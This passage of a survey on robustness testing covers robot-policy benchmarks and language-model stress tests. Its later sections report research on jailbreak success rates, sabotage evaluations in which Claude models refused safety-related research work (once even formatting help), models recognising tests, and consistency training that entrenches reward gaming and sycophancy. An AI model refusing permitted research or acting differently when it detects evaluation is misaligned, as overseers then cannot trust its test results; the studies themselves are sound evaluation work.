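| Main camera's field of view | 2 to 18 degrees wider or narrower | 74% | 33%, 93% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 1 to 15 degrees, 2 to 30 mm | 77% | 67%, 88% |
| Table height | 1 to 10 cm | 77% | 56%, 92% |
| Gripper pads | 5 to 25% larger or smaller | 84% | 75%, 89% |
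| Strength of commands | 5 to 50% too strong or too weak | 88% | 76%, 97% |
| Noise in reported hand position | 2 to 50 mm, 0.5 to 8 degrees | 92% | 84%, 97% |

Success tended to fall as severity rose in 287 of the 292 combinations of model, task group and factor for which Cui and colleagues could measure a trend. This count excludes the control rate, whose levels don't run from easy to hard. The result gives the continuity assumption some support for in-range shifts, at least for average success. It is weaker evidence about individual runs, because a steady average can hide a particular starting position from which the robot always fails.

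A model's results on one factor are a poor guide to its results on another. X-VLA succeeds in 97% of runs with a miscalibrated arm, the best result of the eight models, but in only 30% with the camera moved. It probably copes with the miscalibrated arm because it outputs the position its hand should reach and so can keep correcting the error, while most of the others output a small movement relative to where the hand is. That design doesn't help when a model misreads the scene. Similarly, extra training on changed camera views helped another model with those views but not with hardware faults that leave the image unchanged.

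The designers' expectations were also unreliable. Before running the tests, Cui and colleagues recorded a prediction that changing the control rate would do little harm. But the success rate fell to 15% when the arm received five commands a second instead of twenty. In a replay of one example, at the normal rate the arm completed about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrived, compared with about 64% at the slower rate. The policy had learned to command much larger movements than were needed, so the arm overshot at the slower rate.

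Running many episodes doesn't remove the uncertainty. The middle level alone has 168,000 episodes, and if they were independent, the 95% interval for average success would be 76.5% to 76.9%. Cui and colleagues instead treated the forty tasks as the independent units, which made the interval about twelve times as wide, from 74.2% to 78.9%.

### Changes from the camera to the motors

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of change, with fewer runs of each. Its 22 perturbations alter the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its commands or the scene, at three severity levels. Seven models were tested in 93,800 runs. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal runs and 40% to 63% of perturbed ones.

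The ranking of the models changed too. AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT in normal conditions (95% against 94%) but much worse under perturbation (50% against 58%). The perturbation averages weight all 22 perturbations equally, so they depend on which ones the designers included. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, ranks first of the seven models overall but fourth on the ten perturbations that affect vision.

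Some perturbations harm certain models far more than others, in ways that can't be predicted from success rates under normal conditions. Adding one distracting clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's from 95% to 1.5%, while the other five models kept most of their success. Strong motion blur reduced π0.5's success rate to 0.5%, but TBD-VLA still succeeded in 64.5% of runs.

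One perturbation changes the friction and mass of objects together. Each takes a random value between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal at the mildest level, and between half and twice normal at the strongest. Widening the range made almost no difference to success rates. π0.5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs at the mildest level and 71% at the strongest, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 67.5% and 66.5%. On average, the models retained 70% of their normal success rate, one of the better results among the 22 perturbations.

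Taken at face value, this result is strange, because π0.5's success rate falls 30 percentage points from its normal 97% when friction and mass change by a quarter or less, but falls no further when they halve or double.

### Losses that may come from the test software

The friction result is one case of a wider pattern. These are π0.5's success rates under seven of the perturbations in *LIBERO-MOR*:

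| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression (JPEG quality 90, 50, 20) | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 71.0% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| Friction and mass | 66.5% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Missing readings of the robot's own state (10%, 50%, 100% of the time) | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Noise in hand position (10, 30, 50 mm) | 68.5% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Motion blur (5, 9, 15 pixels) | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
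| Extra objects in the scene (1, 3, 5) | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

π0.5 loses 22.5 points under JPEG compression at quality 90, which is hard for a person to see. It loses at least 21 points at the mildest setting of each of the 22 perturbations, and OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and GR00T N1.7 each lose at least 22. Each figure comes from 200 runs, with a standard error of about three points, so chance can't explain such large losses across so many perturbations. The mildest hardware changes in *LIBERO-RIG* cause an average loss of less than two points.

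The policies may really be this fragile, or something in the test software may lower success whenever a perturbation is switched on. The second explanation is an inference from the published results, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Results from another benchmark support this. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which also uses LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of runs whether the instructions were original or reworded. In *LIBERO-MOR*, even the mildest rewording lowers its success rate by 26 points. The two benchmarks use different rewordings and different selections of tasks, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

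A loss of about 25 points could mean that one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks fails completely whenever a perturbation is on. *LIBERO-MOR* stops every run after 220 steps. *LIBERO-RIG* allows that many for a group of short tasks, but another group has long tasks, such as putting two pots on a stove. If the limit somehow affected only the perturbed runs, it could cause this loss. However, π0.5 succeeds in 93% of runs with five extra objects on the table, so no whole group can be failing there. It is also unclear why a robot would do better as the table gets more crowded.

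Some of the perturbed results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carry the fingerprint of an older version of the test plan. That can't fully explain their loss either, because GR00T N1.7 and UniVLA show the same loss.

An easy check would be to run each perturbation at zero strength through the same software. Cui and colleagues ran something close to this by accident. One of their models, NORA, doesn't use the wrist camera, so moving that camera should change nothing. But the outcome differed from the normal run in 30 of 2,000 episodes, with a net gain of four successes. They could not explain the differences and declined to interpret any effect of that size.

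Until someone runs such a check on *LIBERO-MOR*, its comparisons between severity levels are more reliable than its comparisons with normal runs, because a fault of this kind would probably affect all three levels. Motion blur almost certainly makes π0.5 perform much worse, but the overall success rates of 40% to 63% may be too low.

### Two benchmarks disagree about position noise

Both benchmarks add random errors to the robot's reading of its own hand position, but the results differ greatly. At the middle level of *LIBERO-RIG*, the success rate is 93.1%, compared with 93.2% normally. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the models retain an average of 39% of their normal success rate, and no model retains more than 51%.

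The size of the noise doesn't explain this, because the ranges overlap (2 to 50 mm in the first benchmark and 10 to 50 mm in the second). Both benchmarks test OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. With 50 mm of noise, each keeps at least 90% of its normal success rate in *LIBERO-RIG*. In *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 11.5% of runs and π0.5 in 31%.

The noise may be entering at different points. A robot's position readings go to both the policy, which chooses actions, and the controller, the low-level program that carries out the policy's commands. Cui and colleagues first corrupted only the policy's input. They then ran a control experiment that put the same noise into the controller's own position estimate instead, and 20 mm of noise there cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47%. A policy that locates the robot's hand from the camera image can work despite a wrong reading, but it can't compensate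 for a controller that moves the arm to the wrong place.

The noise in *LIBERO-MOR* may corrupt the controller as well as the policy's inputs. The main text describes the noise only as a change to those inputs, but the table of settings gives its injection point as "State", whereas missing readings go in at "Sensor". The results also suggest that the noise reaches the arm. π0.5 does no worse when all its state readings are missing than when a tenth of them are, so it probably makes little use of them. Noise in those readings should then hardly affect it, yet stronger noise cuts its success from 68.5% to 31%. GR00T N1.7 and UniVLA show the same pattern.

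This argument is also an inference, and it has gaps. A policy might work when a reading is always zero but perform badly when it fluctuates. Noise in the joint angles, which the table also lists under "State", does little extra harm. OpenVLA-OFT fits the argument worst. Its success rate falls to 6.5% in *LIBERO-MOR* when all the readings are missing, but Cui and colleagues could corrupt its reported hand position completely without lowering its success rate on one group of tasks. The injection point can't explain that difference, because both changes affect only the policy's input. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of the model. *LIBERO-MOR* may also have removed the gripper reading, which *LIBERO-RIG* left unchanged.

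So the injection point probably explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. The control covers only one model, one group of tasks and 100 episodes at each noise level. Repeating *LIBERO-MOR*'s test with the noise going only to the policy would settle most of the question.

The reassuring average in *LIBERO-RIG* includes two models out of eight, NORA and MolmoAct, that never receive the position reading and so could not have failed the test. X-VLA, which does use the reading, loses 20 points at the harshest level. Cui and colleagues add that a faulty sensor in a real arm would give wrong readings to both the policy and the controller, so their test understates the danger. "Position noise" refers to two families of perturbation, and passing a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

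### Before the run or during it

Most tests make their changes before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes of this kind and 20 that happen while the robot is working. Changes during a run lowered the success rate by 26.5 percentage points on average.

The timing of a change can greatly affect a test's result. The model LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera's position changed before the run, and in 60.8% when it changed during the run. The pattern reversed when the object's destination moved instead, with success in 56.7% of runs if it moved before the run and 29.2% if it moved partway through.

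Both results make sense, because a robot that starts with a normal view can do part of the job before the camera moves, whereas a robot already carrying a bowl to a plate has to change its plan when the plate moves. But the benchmark doesn't show that the two camera changes were equally large or lasted equally long. A change before the run lasts for the whole episode, while one during the run may be temporary. Some of the 54-point gap may therefore reflect a smaller or shorter camera change rather than better adaptation. The average also doesn't show that, on one group of tasks, LingBot-VA never succeeded with either camera change.

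Tests with similar names can also differ greatly between benchmarks. π0.5 never succeeded in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* when the camera's position changed before the run, but averaged 74% success over the five camera positions in *LIBERO-RIG*. LingBot-VA averaged 32% on the long tasks under *LIBERO-RIG*'s control rates, but 92% on a *LIBERO-Pro2.0* test of delays and other fixed changes in timing.

Every policy did fairly well on the reworded instructions, and π0.5's performance didn't drop at all. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes models that followed nearly the same path when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. They made grasping motions for an object that was no longer there, or reached for the place where it had usually been during training. The paper cautions that these examples don't prove memorisation. Still, a policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords it,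 which could explain the good results. Asking for a different object in the same scene would test whether a policy follows its instruction.

### Several changes at once

The tests so far change one thing at a time, so they don't show how a robot handles several changes at once. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports results for combined changes, including one task where the robot has to fit an object through an altered opening and the object's colour has also changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 69.6% of runs when only the opening is altered and 94.2% when only the colour is changed. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 66% of runs with both, but it succeeds in only 12.5%.

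The low scores on this combination may be weaker evidence than they look that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations. All five policies tested on it score between 9.2% and 12.9%, although they differ widely in design. The benchmark has eight tasks, so a policy that could do only one of them would score about 12.5%. Perhaps every policy can still do the same single task and none of the others. If so, the combination may have made the other seven tasks close to impossible, and the scores would reflect the design of the test rather than the robustness of the robots. This explanation is also an inference from the numbers.

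Another set of results is hard to interpret. π0.5 succeeds in 65% of runs with a disturbance that forces it to recover partway through a task. Its success rate falls to 17.5% when someone also restates the instruction during the run, and to 21.7% when the scene's appearance and the wording of the instruction both change. These additions do little harm by themselves. They may interact with the disturbance, or the disturbance may have been stronger in the combined runs.

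Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested combinations of perturbations on simpler simulated robots. For a one-legged hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, added pushes and noise, and delayed the commands, with ranges taken from a study of real humanoid robots. They ran a similar test on an arm that pushes an object. Under the full combination, the strongest policies from two kinds of training got less than half their normal score, and scored lower than under any of its parts.

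This finding shows that a developer can't treat the worst single-change result as a lower limit on the robot's performance. It doesn't show that the changes make each other worse, because a combination should do more harm than any one of its parts even if each part causes failures independently. These studies suggest that combined changes are harder than single ones, but nobody has measured well how much harder.

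### Training for robustness

A developer who finds a weakness will usually train the policy against it, which can work very well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports results for π0.5 after extra training on 80 demonstrations covering five kinds of change. On tasks other than those demonstrated, its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8% to 21% with a shifted camera.

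*RobustRLlib* is a broader comparison that includes 17 training methods designed for robustness, six standard ones, and 273 perturbation settings. All the methods use *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from rewards. The main comparison covers 20 methods and 220 settings, which it sorts into four levels. For the walking robots, the first level changes gravity by 10% and the last by 40%.

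The robust methods scored higher at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the first level to 5.1 at the last, on a scale with fixed reference scores of 0 and 100. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. A developer who measured the benefit of robust training under mild changes and assumed it would hold for larger, out-of-range ones would therefore overestimate it.

A method's purpose only partly predicted its strengths, so a developer can't infer a policy's likely strengths from the name of its training method. Among the methods that learn by acting in a simulator, a version of domain randomization did best against changes in physics, as its designers intended, but also against delays. A method that trains against an adversary corrupting the robot's observations did best against corrupted observations, but also against corrupted commands. Among the methods that learn from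 a fixed set of recordings, the best method depended on the type of change.

Severity scales are just as hard to compare, because how large a change looks to the test's designer can be a poor guide to how much it affects the policy. *RobustRLlib* also tests π0.5 on using two robot arms to put a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level, blur changed the camera image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

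The battery test ties two of its scales to measurements from a real robot. The robot's logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds between decision and movement, which falls on the second of the four levels, as does the measured noise in the commands. The third and fourth levels on these scales are therefore harsher than the conditions in the logs. Most of the scales in these benchmarks aren't tied to hardware measurements, and all the test runs took place in simulation, so they don't show whether real robots would rank the same way.

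### The drawer

All the results so far measure task completion, sometimes with partial credit. One experiment in *RobustRLlib* shows how much that can leave out.

A policy controls a simulated arm that has to open a cabinet drawer by more than 30 cm. Training varied the friction, the cabinet's mass, the arm's stiffness, the drawer's damping and the delay in the arm's commands. The test is demanding by ordinary standards, because each of its fourteen conditions pushed one factor past its training range. The cabinet's mass, for instance, varied between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal in training and was 0.6 or 1.4 times normal in the test.

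A policy trained with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs, as did a second policy trained with SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes. Based on success rate alone, a developer would have no reason to prefer either.

The experiment also tracked a running penalty tied to the arm's joint limits, with a safety budget for each run. The SPiDR policy stayed within the budget in 84% of its runs. The policy trained with domain randomization exceeded it in every run, even though it passed the performance test almost perfectly.

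The same study found a similar but milder result for a walking humanoid. The two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of runs with delayed commands.

The drawer result is unsurprising, because ordinary domain randomization doesn't penalise a policy for straining the arm's joints. The designers chose the budget, and a looser one would have given a better score. But finding the problem required a second measurement on the same runs, because adding conditions to the performance test would not have revealed it.

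## Controlled stress tests of language models

The hardware tests on robots checked that each job was still possible after the change. Tests of language models need a similar check, but no program can determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. Testers therefore ask people or other models to judge, or write questions whose correct answers are known from how they were built.

### Typos, padding, added text and paraphrases

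*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions in eight standard benchmarks in four ways. Word-level changes introduce typos, split or merge words, add spaces, or drop small words such as "the". Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question. Augmentation adds text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each question by changing its vocabulary, changing its syntax, or following no particular rule.

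A model judged 100 examples of each change on each benchmark to check whether the questions kept their meaning. Three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the changes most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and merged words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information. That average includes changes like padding, which could hardly remove any information.

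The table gives the accuracy lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
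| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the average drop across benchmarks, using the most harmful change in the family for each one, so a typical typo lowers scores less than the figures in the first column. In a separate experiment with three of the worst word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points. It still lost 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

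Typos hurt the performance of all eight models, large and small, while paraphrases barely affect seven of them. The paraphrase result may overstate the models' robustness because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, GPT-4o may have turned the questions into more standard language that is easier for a model to process. Passing the paraphrase test is therefore better evidence that a model can handle rewording by GPT-4o than that it can handle rewording by a tired person on a phone.

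Here too, some pairs of changes did far more harm than single changes, cutting the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on one benchmark by about 45%. The order of the changes also affected the result.

*Brittlebench* also has a brittleness score, which estimates how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. For each question i, let p_i be the share of its versions that the model answers correctly. The total variance in right and wrong answers is the variance of p_i between questions plus the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures variation between versions of the same question. The score is the second term divided by the total. It is roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

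A model can have a high brittleness score and still perform very well. Suppose a model always answers 95% of the questions correctly and gets the other 5% right half the time. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but its brittleness score is 51%, because it makes so few errors that don't depend on wording. The researchers ran each version only once, so the score counts random variation between runs as an effect of wording. They therefore describe the score as an upper bound.

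### How much of the loss comes from scoring

Oddly, padding with a few quotation marks or blank lines lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy more than twice as much as the smaller Qwen 3 4B's, although it didn't change the question. The testers had asked for an answer letter, and padding might lead a model to reply in another form, which the scoring program marks wrong.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that mistakes of this kind explain much of the sensitivity that earlier studies measured. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates, which varied the instructions and the layout of the options. They scored the answers both with a conventional program, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option or searched the reply for an expected pattern, and with another language model, which read the reply and judged whether it matched the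 right answer.

With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A conventional program also gave stable results on a mathematics benchmark, where it could recognise equivalent expressions. The instability therefore came from careless matching, which a tester can fix without using a model as judge.

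But individual answers still changed in the same study. Human annotators read the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but the template changed the verdict on the other 27%. Accuracy barely moved because gains and losses can cancel in an average.

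The share of stable questions was lowest, at 52%, on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its answer may be a guess that changes with the wording, so missing knowledge probably explains part of the instability. The cause matters less for safety, because if a model refuses a dangerous request in eleven templates and complies in the twelfth, a user who happens to use the twelfth still gets the help.

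*Brittlebench*'s paraphrase results support the scoring argument, since none of its six open models lost more than 1.2 points. The argument explains the typo results less well, because a typo in the question is unlikely to change the format of a model's answer. GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points under paraphrase has no clear explanation. Having someone read the replies to the padded questions would show how much of that loss is real.

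### Irrelevant text

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and made 58,052 versions of them, each with one irrelevant sentence added. For example, a problem about fairground tickets might include a sentence about how far a character's neighbour rides to the bus station. The added sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected with the problem, and in the size of their numbers. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged.

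When irrelevant sentences were added to the problems, no method solved every version of more than 18% of the problems it could solve in their original form. This measure is very strict because each problem had about 580 versions. A model that failed on only 0.3% of versions, independently, would also solve every version of only about 18% of problems. The figure therefore shows that the models of 2023 were unreliable, but not how often they failed. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved their results.

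*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) included math word problems with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Across a full set of these problems, one small model's accuracy fell by over 65%, and the stronger o1-preview also did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause usually didn't restore its accuracy, although a few weaker models improved a lot. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

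One objection is that the clause changes the problem. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, and "but" suggests that the small kiwis affect the count. A model that subtracts them may have misunderstood the question, which is a different fault from being unable to reason. The team did not release the problems, so outsiders couldn't check how many were ambiguous in this way.

Later tests address the objection in different ways. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a new set of problems for 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the extra clauses, and only those that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant were kept. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from a graph of how quantities depend on one another, so they know exactly what the solution requires. The models they tested still chose wrong steps and made arithmetic errors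 when the graph contained distractions, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Adding irrelevant material does much less harm to recent models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to combine a few rules in a four-step deduction while ignoring the rest. Most open models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least three answered every question correctly with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. The results showed little sign that larger models, or models trained to reason, were consistently harder to distract.

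Distractions that resemble the task still cause large losses. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 with three kinds of added text: a random document, a random conversation, or a misleading passage that a model had written to suit the question. They report losses of up to 80%, but they used the harmonic mean of eleven scores, which a single very low score can drag down. For the worst-affected model, one score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its loss is 45% with an ordinary average.

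Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, has an ordinary average of 80 without added text, 74 with a random document, 67 with a random conversation and 57 with a misleading passage. The misleading passage was written to look relevant, so it could reasonably count as evidence in tasks where the model has to answer from documents. Some of the drop to 57 may therefore not be a failure to ignore irrelevant text.

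Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to cause misalignment. They cite a test of social bias on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93% to 33.7%. But in their results, those low scores came after the misleading passages. With random documents, the two models scored 90% and 87%, respectively. A set of questions about a model's wish to survive provides better evidence, since Gemini's score on it fell from 84.4% to 53.7% after an unrelated conversation.

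### Harmful requests

Safety testers often report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this rate depends on the rest of the prompt, using 520 harmful requests and seven open models of at most eight billion parameters. Each prompt could include or omit three elements: a standing instruction to be harmless, a sentence prescribing how the reply should begin, and one of four techniques for getting round a model's refusals. Small changes to the prompt could significantly raise or lower the rate.

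"Significantly" here means statistically significant. With 520 requests, a change of about six points in a rate near 50% would qualify, so the word covers both modest and large effects. More importantly, these elements do more than reword the request. An instruction to be harmless ought to change what a model does, and a model that ignored it would be worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that models behave erratically when the meaning stays fixed, but good evidence that an attack success rate describes a model together with its standing instructions. A developer who measures the rate with a cautious instruction in place has not measured it for customers who remove that instruction.

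### Changing the story around the task

Tests of a model's disposition need larger changes than rewording, because a tendency to sabotage or deceive may depend on the task's purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model under test works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to do its job badly on purpose. As in Anthropic's audit, a second model simulates the user and the results of the assistant's actions.

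The designers varied four settings:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would alter the assistant itself or a different model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A grading model flagged a few cases of sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and judged every case they read to be a false alarm.

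Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research, and the aim of the research affected their refusals most. They refused safety-related work, such as reducing self-preservation, far more often than general research. Whether the work would alter the assistant made no difference overall, so a tester who had varied only that setting would have reported that the refusal rate was stable. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the test, when one of the researchers asked it to help format the descriptions of these scenarios.

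The settings were harder to control than friction in a simulator. The designers had told the second model to look for misalignment, and it sometimes altered a harmless task to make it more troubling. For example, it turned a mathematics project into one that taught a model to do pupils' homework for them. When the designers removed the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

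### Consistency is not safety

Tests of consistency are useful only alongside a measure of whether the behaviour was acceptable. A model that explains how to forge a prescription in response to all ten rewordings of the request is perfectly consistent. Success retention has the same problem if a tester applies it to refusals, because a model that refuses the same 40% of harmful requests before and after rewording scores 100%.

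The difference has practical consequences, because developers also use *consistency training*, which trains a model to give similar answers to related inputs. One version works like this:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21.
2. Record its answer.
3. Add something that might sway it, such as a user's wrong answer.
4. Train the model to give its original answer anyway.

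If the original answer was sound, the training makes the model harder to sway. If it wasn't, the training spreads the fault.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how often the misbehaviour decreased across all seven. The last two columns give the average percentage-point change in its rate for two methods that pair a plain prompt with a swayed one. The first method matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts, and the second matches its answers, as in the steps above.

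| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it decreased | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice spreading beyond the topic of training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Gaming the measure of success | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Relying on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The proposed explanation is that gaming takes many forms, so pressure to be consistent disrupts it, whereas agreeing with the user is one simple behavior that persists through rewording. The models that agreed too readily often did so even in their plain answers, and training then used those answers as its target.

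The danger may be smaller for finished products. Consistency training raised the rate of false agreement by an average of 19.8 points in Meta's Llama models without instruction training, but barely changed it in those with instruction training. All the faults in the study were induced on purpose, and naturally occurring faults may respond differently.

Its results on ordinary harmful requests are more worrying. On a separate test, the models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. Further training of any kind might have weakened the refusals, so this doesn't establish that consistency was the cause. Either way, a developer has to repeat the safety tests after training for consistency.

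### What rewording leaves in place

Ten rewordings of the forgery request share almost everything except their wording. Each is sent alone, with no earlier conversation and no sign of who wants the answer or why. A model can take these features as signs of a test and refuse all ten for that reason. Moving from such a test to a real conversation is an outside-family shift, and adding more rewordings doesn't test how the model handles it.

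Evaluation awareness covers both a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and its tendency to say so. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the ability in twelve models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

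Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These figures can be used in Santos-Grueiro's bound, which limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in use, based on how well the best possible guesser can tell the two apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.89 corresponds to about 81% correct guesses on an even mix of transcripts. Under the bound, how often a model takes some action could then differ by about 62 percentage points between tests and use. Even the lowest result, 0.76, allows a difference of 38 points. The models may behave the same in both settings, but these transcripts are too easy to tell apart for the bound to offer much reassurance.

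The measurement has its own biases. Every model that judged the transcripts rated real use of Claude models as more like real use than that of other models, and the identity of the model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last replies in a real conversation with new ones from another model did not remove this bias. Using a fixed set of questions also understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The method cannot show whether a model is answering honestly about what it has recognised.

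Souly and colleagues also measured how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it didn't. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never did, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, so its zero is not comparable. A model may also recognise a test without saying so.

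On ordinary coding tasks, the test environment was realistic enough that the best model could tell its transcripts from real use only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot because the stakes were so high. A model's behaviour in them could still be representative if it would be equally suspicious of a real task with such high stakes, but nobody can check this until models do such work routinely.

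### Separating the frame from the wording

Telling a model that it is being tested also changes the prompt's wording, and any rewording may alter the answer. Comparing answers with and without the announcement therefore mixes the effect of what the model is told with the effect of rewording. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a paired design to separate the two effects in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*.

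The researchers word each request in two ways, A and B, and place each version in three frames. One frame describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, another as a message from a user in a live interaction, and the third simply as a request. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The model answers each of the six combinations seven times. The frame effect is the difference in refusal rate between the evaluation and live frames, averaged over A and B. The wording effect is the difference in refusal rate between A and B, averaged over the three frames. If the frame effect is larger than the wording effect, or more consistent in direction, ordinary sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain it.

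Suppose a model refuses A in 80% of answers under the evaluation frame and 50% under the live frame, and refuses B in 70% and 40%. The frame then changes the refusal rate by 30 points. If A and B also differ by 10 points under the neutral frame, the wording changes the rate by 10 points.

In a pilot with 20 requests, OLMo 3 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation frame, 55.0% under the live frame and 47.5% under the neutral frame. The gap between evaluation and neutral is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between evaluation and live could be chance. Without the live frame, researchers could have mistaken the effect of mentioning any setting for an effect of mentioning a test. The model also gave harmful answers less often under the evaluation frame than under the live one (3.6% against 7.1%), although 29 of its 48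 harmful answers were to a single request.

By contrast, Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5 mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused between 9 and 20 points less often under the evaluation frame than under the live one. But a second judge, which checked for unsafe content rather than whether the model had helped, agreed poorly with the first, and with its scores most of the differences between models were no longer significant.

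Burnat and Davidson leave the direct comparison of frame with wording to a larger study. They plan 480 requests, but estimate that detecting the difference in refusals between the evaluation and live frames would take 884. The comparison also needs a correction because, for each request, the frame effect compares 14 answers with 14, while the wording effect compares 21 with 21. If neither had any effect and the model refused about half the time, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 15 points between frames and 12 between wordings, assuming independent answers. Comparing the raw sizes would therefore favour the frame even if it had no effect.

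## Experiments with kinds of perturbation that were left out

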